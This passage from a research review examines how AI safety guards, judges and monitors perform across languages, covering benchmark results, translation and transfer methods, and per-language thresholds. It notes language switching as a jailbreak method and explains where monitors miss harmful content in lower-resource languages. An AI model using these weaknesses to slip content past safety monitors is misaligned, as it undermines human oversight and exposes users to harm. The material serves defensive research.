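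Qwen's Chinese results suggest that differences in definitions can matter more than differences in language. On Chinese translations of two English prompt benchmarks, Llama Guard 3's F1 was 46.6 on one, compared with 53.8 in English, and 70.3 on the other, compared with 76.4. On Qwen's own set of politically sensitive Chinese prompts, it scored 19.8, while Qwen3Guard scored 88.6. Llama Guard 3 can evidently classify Chinese text, but it had not learned Qwen's rules about political content, and many people outside China would not want it to. This is concept shift, so training on more Chinese text labelled under the old rules would not help.

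Many people mix two languages when they write. A Nigerian tweet may combine English and Pidgin, and a message in India may switch between Hindi and English within a sentence. A training set made of translations contains little mixed text, because each example is wholly in one language. Qwen screened its translations for mixed languages, which is a sensible check on a translation system but tends to remove the kind of text that bilingual users produce. Attackers can exploit this weakness, and Krasnodębska and colleagues list switching languages within a prompt among the known jailbreak methods.

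### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that language models themselves, unlike the guards, are often no less safe in other languages than in English. They ran 61 configurations of 16 models on all ten languages of MultiJail, ten times per prompt, and collected 1.9 million responses. In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the most unsafe responses.

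The 22 configurations are not independent, because the same model can be counted at up to four randomness settings. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Counting each model once gives six of 16 models, a similar share. The reversal was large for Grok, which answered 22.0% of the prompts unsafely in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek answered only about 3% unsafely overall, so its differences between languages must be small.

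Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why a given prompt succeeds in a given language. They adapted a formula from educational testing, where statisticians use it to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here the model is the pupil, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ( α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)] )

| Symbol | Meaning | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety | Model |
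| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | How much harder the language makes prompts in general | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe models | Prompt |

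The function σ again turns any number into a probability. As an invented example, suppose that α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0.5. In English, where δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, the chance of a safe response is σ(1.5), or 82%. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the chance drops to σ(1.0), or 73%. If the translation also changed the prompt, adding a τ of 1.5, the chance drops to σ(−0.5), or 38%. A plain success rate would not separate the effects of δ, γ and τ.

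The data alone can't fully separate γ, δ and τ. Adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does moving a constant from γ to every τ in a language. Zhang and colleagues resolve the second ambiguity by choosing 40 prompts that behave similarly in all languages, holding their τ near zero, and assuming that most other values of τ are small. Their method for choosing those prompts worked well in simulations where translation made some prompts harder and others easier, but it broke down when half of the prompts became harder and none easier. The estimates of τ are therefore more reliable for identifying prompts that are unusual for their language than for measuring how hard the language is overall.

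High values of τ were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and they were more concentrated in physical crimes such as theft than in subjects like discrimination. Measured translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, but six of the most extreme cases were severe mistranslations. Native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with flawless translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a prompt that mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers.

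GPT-5.2 graded the responses, so the results depend on its judging equally well in all ten languages. On a sample of 300 responses, its safe-or-unsafe labels matched those of two human raters 93% and 97% of the time. Average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.96 in English and 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, but 0.73 in Chinese and Bengali. With 30 responses per language, one or two disagreements can produce such differences. The lower agreement in Chinese and Bengali is still a little worrying, because these were two of the three languages in which native speakers helped with the ratings. For most of the others, the raters relied on Google Translate, which may have made hard-to-judge responses seem clearer than they were.

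The measured unsafe share also depended on the judge. For one GPT-4o mini configuration, it was 9.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 6.6% with GPT-5.2.

These results are compatible with the poor results of guards in Arabic, because a model's refusals and a guard's accuracy measure different things. A guard that fails to understand a harmful prompt lets it through, whereas a chatbot that fails to understand one often gives a useless answer, which counts as safe. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of responses, too few to explain the reversal. A chatbot can also score well on MultiJail by refusing too much, since the test is meant to contain only harmful prompts.

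How often users get unsafe answers depends on both the chatbot and the guard. Suppose that a chatbot answers 5% of harmful prompts unsafely in both English and Arabic, and that it sits behind Nemotron V2, which flags 86% of harmful prompts in English and 43% in Arabic. If the guard's misses are unrelated to the chatbot's unsafe answers, 0.7% of harmful English prompts and 2.8% of Arabic ones will get an unsafe answer, making the rate for the complete system about four times as high in Arabic.

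Joshi and colleagues found that most of the open-weight models they tested were less safe outside English. Gemma 3 27B was an exception, with 91% safe responses in English and 93% in other languages. They used CultureGuard to classify responses as safe or unsafe, so any harmful answers it missed in other languages would have made the models look safer in those languages than they were.

### Benchmarks made from English

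In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of them specifically about safety. They found that benchmarks commonly rely on translated English prompts, report averages that hide differences between languages, and make little use of local categories of harm. They argue that covering more languages does not by itself show how people express harm in those languages.

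Translating test prompts can make the gap in a guard's performance between languages look larger or smaller than it is. A bad translation may turn a harmful prompt into a harmless one, and a guard that correctly passes it is counted as having missed a harmful prompt, which exaggerates the gap. Even a good translation lacks local slang and insults, so it probably understates the gap. Krasnodębska and colleagues list many studies that used automatic translation alone, and some in which people checked only a small part of the translations.

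Native speakers translated MultiJail by hand, so its translations are among the better ones. But when Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of them, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, the raters found 40 to be poor or unintelligible and another 66 to have notable problems, 11% in all.

Some of the English originals are faulty too. Vajjala found "Who are the people getting married?" and "What are the duties of a good wife?" among the prompts that MultiJail counts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 prompts, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. If those ratings are right, a perfect guard would flag about 86% of MultiJail. Granite Guardian and PolyGuard flagged 91% in English, so part of their apparent lead in recall must come from false alarms. A guard that flags slightly fewer prompts in another language may be correctly passing some of the harmless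 ones.

Mustafa and Wu recommend using prompts written by native speakers, covering dialects and mixed-language text, reporting results separately for each language, and giving false positives as much attention as missed harm. The Aya results for Hindi show why a benchmark with native prompts also needs translated prompts to compare languages.

### The language of the policy

For guards that take a written policy as input, the language of the policy may also affect the verdict. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested this with 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officers who interview them might ask a chatbot, and an identical set in Farsi. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered all 60. Three guards then checked every answer against the same policy in English and in Farsi. FlowJudge and Glider score text on a five-point scale, and GPT-5-nano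 was prompted to give a yes-or-no verdict.

When the language of the policy changed, Glider's score for the same answer changed by at least two points in 78 of 180 cases (43%). GPT-5-nano reversed its verdict in about 15% of cases, averaged over three runs. FlowJudge's score changed by two points in only three cases, but it gave nearly everything a high score, so its scores had little room to change.

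The language of the answer mattered too. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, scored the answers by hand. The table compares those scores with FlowJudge's, averaged over the two policies (5 is best):

| Model that wrote the answers | Human, English | Human, Farsi | FlowJudge, English | FlowJudge, Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.60 |
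| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.53 | 4.74 |

The human rater found the Farsi answers worse than the English ones for all three models. FlowJudge did not detect this decline for GPT-4o and Mistral Small, and rated their Farsi answers higher. Glider overstated the decline for Gemini and GPT-4o, marking their Farsi answers down by about 0.6 points, while the human rater saw almost no difference.

Using an English policy did not reliably solve the problem. It brought Glider's scores closer to the human scores in most cases, but GPT-5-nano rejected 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and three under the Farsi policy, while the human rejected none. The guards also invented evidence, more often when Farsi was involved. For example, Glider once criticised an answer for misusing several names that did not appear in it.

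The test is small and uses one person's judgment as its standard of comparison. Glider and FlowJudge also ran only once, so the results don't show how many of Glider's changes are due to the policy's language rather than ordinary variation between runs.

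## Ways of extending a classifier to a new language

A developer whose guard catches 86% of harmful prompts in English but only 43% in Arabic has four main ways to narrow the gap:

| Route | Preparation | Extra cost for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the input and classify it in English | Choose a translator | One translation |
| Translate the training data | Translate the labelled examples once, then retrain | None |
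| Zero-shot transfer through a multilingual model | Train on one or a few languages and rely on the model to cover the rest | None |
| Balanced multilingual data or native annotation | Translate harmful and harmless examples alike, or pay native speakers to label local texts | None |

Many real systems combine several of these.

### Translating the input

The simplest option leaves the classifier alone. A translation system turns each text into English, and an English classifier scores the result.

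Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested this for toxicity in 17 languages, using texts that people had written and labelled. For each language they took the best combination of a translator and an English classifier. They compared it with the best available classifier that reads the language directly but learned from a different kind of data, which is the usual situation for a developer without local labels. Some languages also had a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test. The AUROC scores were:

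| Language | Direct, trained on other data | Translated into English | Direct, trained on matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
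| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.44 to 0.49 | – |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | 0.44 | – |

Translation did better in 13 of these 16 languages. (The seventeenth, Amharic, had no direct classifier trained on other data.) In nine of the 13, the gain is real and fairly large, averaging 0.12. In the other four, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, both methods ranked texts worse than random guessing would.

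A score of 0.38 on more than 5,000 comments is too low to be bad luck. Somebody may have reversed the labels when preparing the data, which came from a single collection for all four languages and Hindi. If so, the best system would get the lowest score, and picking the highest score would pick the worst system. The winners fit this explanation, because the same English-capable classifier came top after translation in all six languages with scores below 0.5 and in none of the others. Whatever the cause, these four wins are not evidence for translation.

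The same problem affects the claim about language resources. Bell and colleagues report that translation helps more in languages with more text on the web, measured by the number of documents in a large web crawl. The six languages with the least text in that comparison are also the six with scores below 0.5. The link with translation quality is more believable, even though it rests on only seven languages. Just one of them, Hindi, has the suspect scores, and a classifier can't detect an insult that the translator has dropped.

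Translation also had more chances to score well in the comparison, because Bell and colleagues tried every pairing of translator and English classifier and kept the best score on the test data. When they used one fixed classifier on both sides of the comparison, translation still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation beat classifiers trained on matching data in three of seven languages and performed about as well in several others, which is impressive for a method that needs no labels in the target language. One of the three wins is hard to believe. In Amharic, translations by a small Llama model gave an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for a classifier trained on the same dataset. This result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

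A language model used as a translator may refuse to translate abuse. The English classifier then scores the refusal instead of the original text, probably as harmless, which lowers recall. Llama refused most often in Thai. After extra training on translation examples, it refused less often in every language, and AUROC rose in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text. Annotators checked a sample of texts that the original model had supposedly refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

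Errors in translating slang are harder to fix because many slurs have no English equivalent. A translator that picks a milder word removes the evidence before the text reaches the classifier. Translation also adds an expense for every text, which matters most for a developer who scores millions of responses as a reward signal.

### Translating the training data

A developer can instead translate the labelled English examples once, keep their labels and train a new classifier on the translations. As the previous section described, this roughly doubled recall on Arabic prompts for one of NVIDIA's guards.

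The best evidence on moral content is from Polish. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate the Twitter and Reddit moral corpora (51,744 posts in total) into Polish for about $200. Skórski prompted the model to preserve tone and replace English slang with natural Polish equivalents.

To see how much moral information survived, Skórski converted every post into a list of numbers with LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, and trained a simple linear classifier on top. One classifier learned from the English posts and another from the Polish versions of the same posts, each tested on held-out posts in its own language. The AUROC scores were:

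| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

No gap exceeds 0.02. Within single topics the gaps are somewhat larger, with a median of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.047, for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter. On the hate speech tweets the gaps are close to zero for care, fairness and authority, and 0.021 for loyalty and sanctity. But the English classifier scored only 0.51 to 0.60 on those tweets, so translation could not have lowered its scores much. Skórski also fine-tuned an entire encoder on each version, instead of training only a linear classifier on top, and again found gaps below 0.02.

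The labels came from annotators who read the English posts. The study shows that a classifier can recover these American annotators' judgments from Polish text, but not whether Polish readers would make the same judgments. Polish annotators might label a joke about a priest as a matter of sanctity more often than the American students who labelled the Reddit corpus did, but the translated corpus would still carry the students' labels. Skórski acknowledges this limit.

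He is less convincing when he attributes the authority gap to real differences in how Polish people express authority rather than to translation error. No Polish person wrote or labelled any of these posts, so the gap must come from the translation or from how well LaBSE represents Polish.

The Polish posts also differ somewhat from those a deployed classifier would receive. The prompts kept Reddit abbreviations and hashtags such as #MeToo in English, so the Polish classifier could rely on cues that most Polish posts lack. Testing it on a few hundred posts by Polish users would show how much this matters.

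Translating one post cost about 0.4 cents. Translating a million incoming posts a day with the same model would therefore cost nearly $4,000 daily, while the training data needs translating only once. Specialised translation systems would make both cheaper.

Translated training data can also contain errors that are easy to miss, especially in languages the developer can't read. Astroware describes several cases in its report on *HaloGuard 1.0*, a guard trained on synthetic prompts in 46 languages. One translator answered a request with a refusal in Swahili, and a filter looking for English refusal phrases let it into the training data as a harmless example. Another produced repetitive loops in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. Astroware caught such cases by comparing each translation with typical refusals in several languages and discarding texts with too much repetition.

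Astroware also had a second model check that each harmful request was still harmful after translation. In a trial on Amharic, the second model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. Astroware switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so quality control is weakest in the languages where translators make the most mistakes.

### Zero-shot transfer through a multilingual model

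A multilingual model tends to represent a sentence and its translation by similar lists of numbers. A classifier that learns from these lists to separate harmful from harmless prompts in one language may therefore work in other languages. If it does, the developer needs no training examples in the new language, translated or otherwise.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, used clustering to choose their training languages. They started from XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages, and gave it the same prompts in each one. They averaged its output for each language and used a clustering algorithm to sort the languages into eight groups based on these averages. They then picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in total, and trained the guard on machine translations of about 30,000 labelled examples.

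On six safety benchmarks, the larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 low-resource languages that were absent from its safety training. Icelandic had the lowest average, at 82.6. This looks like nearly perfect transfer for a model with half a billion parameters.

However, the benchmarks overstate how well CREST performs. Three of them (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam2k) consist of harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on each. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because, as published, it pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on similar subjects, and flagging everything would score 66.7. CREST scored 78.1 in English, 73.7 on average in the 11 unseen languages and 68.6 in Thai. Its advantage over a guard that flags everything therefore fell from 11.4 points in English to 7.0 on average in the unseen languages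 and 1.9 in Thai.

The tests in new languages were machine translations, so IndicSafe, a set of prompts with annotations specific to India, is a better test of performance on local text. The larger CREST scored 81.8 on the original prompts and 84.9 on English translations of them. This small gain suggests that translating the input can still help a guard built for multilingual transfer. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, another benchmark based on local norms, the larger CREST scored 56.8, well below the smaller version (69.4) and PolyGuard (75.7).

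Bansal and Mishra found that a model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, while one trained on Assamese scored 84.7. In Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 86.1 and the model trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. On these benchmarks, direct training on translated examples therefore adds little once a model has been trained on a related language.

#### Probes on shared representations

An activation probe can use the same property of multilingual models. For *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025), the researchers looked for the layer of Llama 3.3 70B where meaning depends least on language. They scored each layer by

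U = (average similarity between a sentence and its own translation) − (average similarity between a sentence and translations of other sentences).

Without the subtraction, a layer that gave every sentence nearly the same representation would score high despite being useless. The best layer for natural languages was layer 57 of 81. On four toxicity datasets, a probe on that layer classified 73% of texts correctly, compared with 59% for a probe on the last layer.

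Verma and colleagues trained the probe on 2,800 examples translated into about half of a set of 53 languages and 20 ciphers, such as base64. It averaged 81.9% accuracy on the languages and ciphers absent from training. PolyGuard, fine-tuned on the same languages, reached 75.1%.

Most of the benchmarks behind this average again contain only harmful prompts. The two exceptions are Toxicity Jigsaw and Toxic Text, where about half the texts are harmless, and on both of them PolyGuard was slightly ahead:

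| Benchmark, unseen languages and ciphers | OmniGuard | Fine-tuned PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.5% | 72.5% |
| AdvBench | 84.3% | 73.6% |
| Toxicity Jigsaw | 72.8% | 74.1% |
| Toxic Text | 71.4% | 72.3% |

OmniGuard may simply flag more. A lower threshold for PolyGuard might close much of the gap.

The probe's accuracy was 68.7% on tweets written by Thai users, far below the 94% it reached on the harmful prompts of MultiJail. A baseline that flags almost nothing scored 39% on the tweets, which implies that about 61% of them are toxic. Flagging every tweet would therefore score about 61%, about 8 points less than the probe.

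The probe takes as little compute to run as other probes, but it requires access to the monitored model's internal states, so an outside company can't attach one to a closed model. Its accuracy also depends on how well the underlying model handles the language. The probe tended to be more accurate in languages where Llama was better at classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

#### Adversarial adaptation for stance

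Where a model's representations of two languages still differ, a developer can make them more similar. Bharathi and Zubiaga (2024) did this for stance towards COVID-19 vaccines in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Stance Detection via Adversarial Language Adaptation*, using 4,493 labelled English tweets for training and French, German and Italian tweets for testing.

They first trained a multilingual BERT encoder and a stance classifier on the labelled tweets. They then adapted a copy of the encoder on unlabelled tweets with the domain-adversarial training described earlier, here used to hide a tweet's language instead of its dataset. An extra penalty kept the encoder from forgetting what it had learned about stance. The stance classifier stayed fixed throughout. The average F1 over the three languages was:

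| Model | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multilingual BERT, English training data | 0.487 | 0.350 |
| Separate encoder and classifier, English training data | 0.450 | 0.510 |
| Separate encoder and classifier, English plus translations | 0.497 | 0.520 |

The full method beats plain multilingual BERT by only 3 points, and translations add one point once the encoder has been adapted. But adaptation lowered F1 in French from 0.50 to 0.16 in the standard model, which updated the encoder and classifier together.

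Even the best version often mistook opposing and neutral tweets for supportive ones. About half of the English training tweets supported vaccination, but only a third of the Italian ones did, and half were neutral. Making two languages indistinguishable to a classifier encourages it to assign labels in the same proportions in both, as with the moral corpora from Twitter and Reddit. This explanation fits the scores, which were lowest for Italian and highest for German, where support was most common, but three languages are too few to confirm it.

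#### Which languages help each other

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MET* that linguistic similarity, not cultural similarity, drives transfer between languages. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on moral dilemmas in one language at a time and tested each version in six languages. Training on Korean raised F1 in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi raised it by the same amount in Korean. Both languages put the verb at the end of the sentence. Transfer was weaker between Chinese and Korean, whose speakers share a Confucian heritage. Chinese training raised the Korean score by 0.8 points, and Korean training lowered the Chinese score by 0.4.

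This evidence is useful but weak, because the effects are small and the explanation is somewhat flexible. Lee and colleagues suggest that Chinese doesn't benefit from its English-like word order because its script is different, but Korean and Hindi also have different scripts.

Culture also had little chance to affect the results on this task. Each dilemma comes with a description of a character's values, and the model has to predict whether the character would find an action acceptable. The correct answer follows from the description, so a Korean and a Mexican reader should agree on it. Cultural similarity might matter much more for a label like "offensive", which depends on the reader's own norms.

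CREST's results also suggest that, when in doubt, training on a varied set of languages is safer than training on one carefully chosen related language. On six Indian languages, a model trained on Hindi averaged 86.3 and one trained on Chinese averaged 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained model was ahead by less than a point. Training on both Hindi and Chinese gave the best average in each group.

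### Balancing harmful and harmless examples

To reduce missed attacks, a developer might translate only the harmful training examples. Astroware did this in an early version of HaloGuard, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with almost complete confidence.

Bayes' rule shows why. For any language L in the training data,

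odds of harm given L = overall odds of harm × P(L | harmful) / P(L | harmless).

Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless English prompts, and the developer adds Chinese translations of only the harmful ones. Every Chinese example is now harmful, so the classifier can label all 1,000 correctly from the script alone, which is much easier than learning what they mean. This is the same kind of shortcut as the football one in the Twitter data. Nothing in the training data requires the classifier to learn more about Chinese, and it would still get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful Chinese prompts.

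Adding the 1,000 harmless prompts in Chinese makes half of the examples in each language harmful. The ratio is then 1, so the script doesn't help predict the label, and the classifier can reduce its errors only by using the content. The developer has to do this for every language, because the classifier could still learn to treat a language as a sign of harm if all the examples in it were harmful.

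The choice of harmless examples also matters. If the harmless Chinese examples were remarks about the weather, the classifier could no longer use Chinese script as a sign of harm, but it could still treat the Chinese word for "bomb" as proof of harm. Astroware therefore translated each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart on the same topic.

Its released data is less balanced than this design suggests. Harmful prompts make up 45% of the English examples but only 25% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Astroware attributes the remaining imbalance to translators, which refused between 5% and 20% of harmful prompts in a typical language. Even a 20% refusal rate would only reduce the harmful share from 45% to about 40%, so most of the difference must have another source. The three Asian languages do have a much larger share of everyday harmless prompts. A classifier that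 used language as a cue would lean towards passing a Chinese prompt, which could lower its recall on harmful prompts in that language.

Adding languages can also make a classifier worse in its original language. In an earlier build, harmless translations grew to about two thirds of the data, and recall on harmful English prompts fell. In response, Astroware limited how many examples each language could contribute per topic, but exempted English.

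### How many native labels are enough

None of these methods covers insults that exist only in the new language, or local judgments about what is offensive. Native speakers have to label texts originally written in that language to cover these.

Extending a classifier to a new language may not require many labels in that language. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) reports results for models fine-tuned on samples of different sizes in Arabic, Spanish, Hindi, Portuguese and Italian. The models needed a small amount of target-language data to perform well, but the benefit of adding more fell off exponentially. Training on English first could replace some of the target-language labels and helped the models generalise.

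English data is a good starting point only if it resembles the target data. Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, compared ways of using a limited number of labels in five languages. Starting from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another worked much better than fine-tuning on the target-language labels alone. Starting from this inference model beat fine-tuning on English hate speech first only where the English data didn't match the domain of the test data.

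No single number of labels closes the gap in every case. In the Nigerian study described earlier, training on roughly 4,000 labelled tweets gave about seven times Perspective's average precision on random tweets, but the classifier was still far from reliable. In the six languages where Bell and colleagues tested all three options, a classifier trained on matching data beat the best direct alternative by 0.12 AUROC on average, and translating the input beat it by 0.11. Russian was the main exception, with a gain of 0.16 from matching data and 0.09 from translation. A developer with a good translator might therefore gain little from native training labels on a generic toxicity task, and much more where local slang or targets dominate.

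Native labels are useful for testing even when the developer trains on translations. With 200 harmful native texts, a recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one between English and Arabic. Native labels could also settle the question the Polish study left open. If Polish annotators relabelled 300 of the translated posts, a ten-percentage-point difference between their agreement with the American labels and the Americans' agreement with each other would be easy to detect.

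## Using a classifier as a monitor in many languages

A developer who has extended a classifier to dozens of languages may still run it as a single monitor with the same threshold for every language. The monitor scores every conversation and raises an alert if the score exceeds the threshold. Somebody then reviews the conversation, perhaps after a language model has screened out obvious false alarms. Nobody reviews conversations below the threshold, so a harmful one that scores too low goes unnoticed.

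### From scores to alerts

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful (the numbers are illustrative). A million conversations then include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones:

| Recall | False positive rate | Harmful, missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 400 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
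| 0.60 | 0.05 | 400 | 49,950 | 1.2% |

If recall drops from 0.90 to 0.60, the number of missed cases quadruples, and some guard models show an even larger drop between English and Arabic. Reviewers would hardly notice the drop to 0.60, because the total number of alerts falls by less than 3%. They would notice a rise in the false positive rate from 0.01 to 0.05, because it gives them nearly five times as much work.

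False alerts can also cause reviewers to miss harmful conversations. If they have time to check 10,890 alerts but receive 50,850, they can check only 21% of them. Choosing at random, they would find about 190 harmful conversations instead of 900. Checking the highest-scoring conversations first would help, but in a queue shared between languages it would also favour any language whose conversations the classifier scores too high.

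Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for the Gemini probes using a weight of 50 for false alarms in unrelated traffic and 5 for missed attacks. A one-point rise in the percentage of false alarms therefore counts as much as a ten-point rise in the percentage of missed attacks. In the example above, 9,990 false alerts would count as much as 100 missed cases, or about 100 false alerts per missed case. In a language where one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the same weights would make each missed case count as much as about 10,000 false alerts. An operator who uses the same weights in every language therefore makes a different trade-off wherever the share of harmful conversations differs.

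### One threshold in 23 languages

A single threshold makes sense only if a score means the same thing in every language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested this in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) with four LLM judges and four reward models. They used RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and its translation into 22 other languages. Each evaluator scored the same 400 rejected responses, 100 from each of four categories, in all 23 languages. A higher score means a better or safer response.

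The scores differed by language for all eight evaluators. The judges averaged 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward models scored Greek highest and English lowest, about one standard deviation apart. Their scores were higher in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's average score and its share of a large web crawl. The correlation was weaker for the judges.

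Zhou and colleagues then set a threshold at the median score for each model and category and compared acceptance rates, the share of responses that passed. The gaps between the languages with the highest and lowest rates, for the reward models, were:

| Category | Gap under one threshold (points) | Gap after per-language correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Difficult chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
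| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

The study's headline gap of 43 points comes from difficult chat, not from safety. It also appears to be an average over the four reward models, so the gap for a single model can be larger. Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of the English safety responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although it picked the better of two responses 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. One prompt is a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. The preferred response challenges the premise and the rejected one accepts it. The model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but it scored the rejected response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the same threshold blocked that response in English and let it through in Ukrainian.

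Two newer judges show the same pattern:

| Judge | Category | Range of average scores (1–5 scale) | Rank correlation with web share | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Difficult chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Difficult chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 |

The two models that Zhou and colleagues call frontier judges date from 2025 and are well behind the best current ones. Judges give whole-number scores, so many responses tie, and a small shift can move many of them across the threshold at once. The prompted judges received their instructions in the language of the response, so some of the difference may come from the instructions. The reward models had no instructions, and the pattern was stronger for them.

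#### Why the scores rise

Zhou and colleagues suspect that evaluators give higher scores when they are uncertain. For each reward model, they added up how improbable each token of a response was under the underlying language model. Languages with higher totals got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But for one model, the average per token was almost the same in Hebrew and English. Its Hebrew total was 2.6 times as high mainly because Hebrew took about 2.6 times as many tokens. The measure is therefore close to a token count, and a reward model that favoured long responses could produce the same correlation.

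Other evidence supports the idea better. For two of the judges, the researchers sampled five judgments of each response and measured how much those judgments disagreed. Languages with more disagreement got higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. Within a single language, though, the less predictable chat responses mostly got lower scores from the reward models, so uncertainty about individual responses can't be the whole cause.

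### From acceptance rates to missed harm

Zhou and colleagues infer that harmful content in lower-resource languages is more likely to pass safety filters. This may well be true, but unequal acceptance rates don't establish it by themselves. If a share π of responses is harmful, and a filter has recall r and false positive rate f, its acceptance rate is

π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f).

Suppose that 10% of responses in each of two languages are harmful, and that a filter blocks 90% of these. If it also blocks 5% of harmless responses in the first language and 45% in the second, it accepts 86.5% of all responses in the first and 50.5% in the second. The same share of harmful responses gets through in both languages. The 36-point gap arises because the filter wrongly blocks more harmless responses for users of the second language.

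The Cambridge study partly avoids this problem because it scored only rejected responses. But a rejected chat response is usually just the worse answer, not a harmful one. Even the safety category includes harmless requests that look dangerous, where the rejected response may be an unnecessary refusal. The 36.9-point gap therefore doesn't measure the difference in recall. Reporting acceptance separately for responses that people labelled harmful would show that difference.

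The median threshold is also unrealistic, since no safety filter would let half of such responses through. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, acceptance rates of 23% in English and 67% in Ukrainian mean that the Ukrainian scores average about 1.2 standard deviations higher. As a rough estimate, a stricter threshold that let through 5% of the English responses would let through about 32% of the Ukrainian ones. The gap would shrink from 44 percentage points to 27, but a rejected Ukrainian response would be more than six times as likely to pass as its English version.

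#### Whether the content was the same

The comparison also depends on the translations. Zhou and colleagues say professional translators produced every language version. However, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the multilingual benchmark, reports that the text was translated with Google Translate and that people then checked the results and removed faulty items. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the original preferences on 80% to 87% of a sample before this refinement and 94% to 98% after it. Part of the rise came from discussing disagreements with the annotators and correcting labels.

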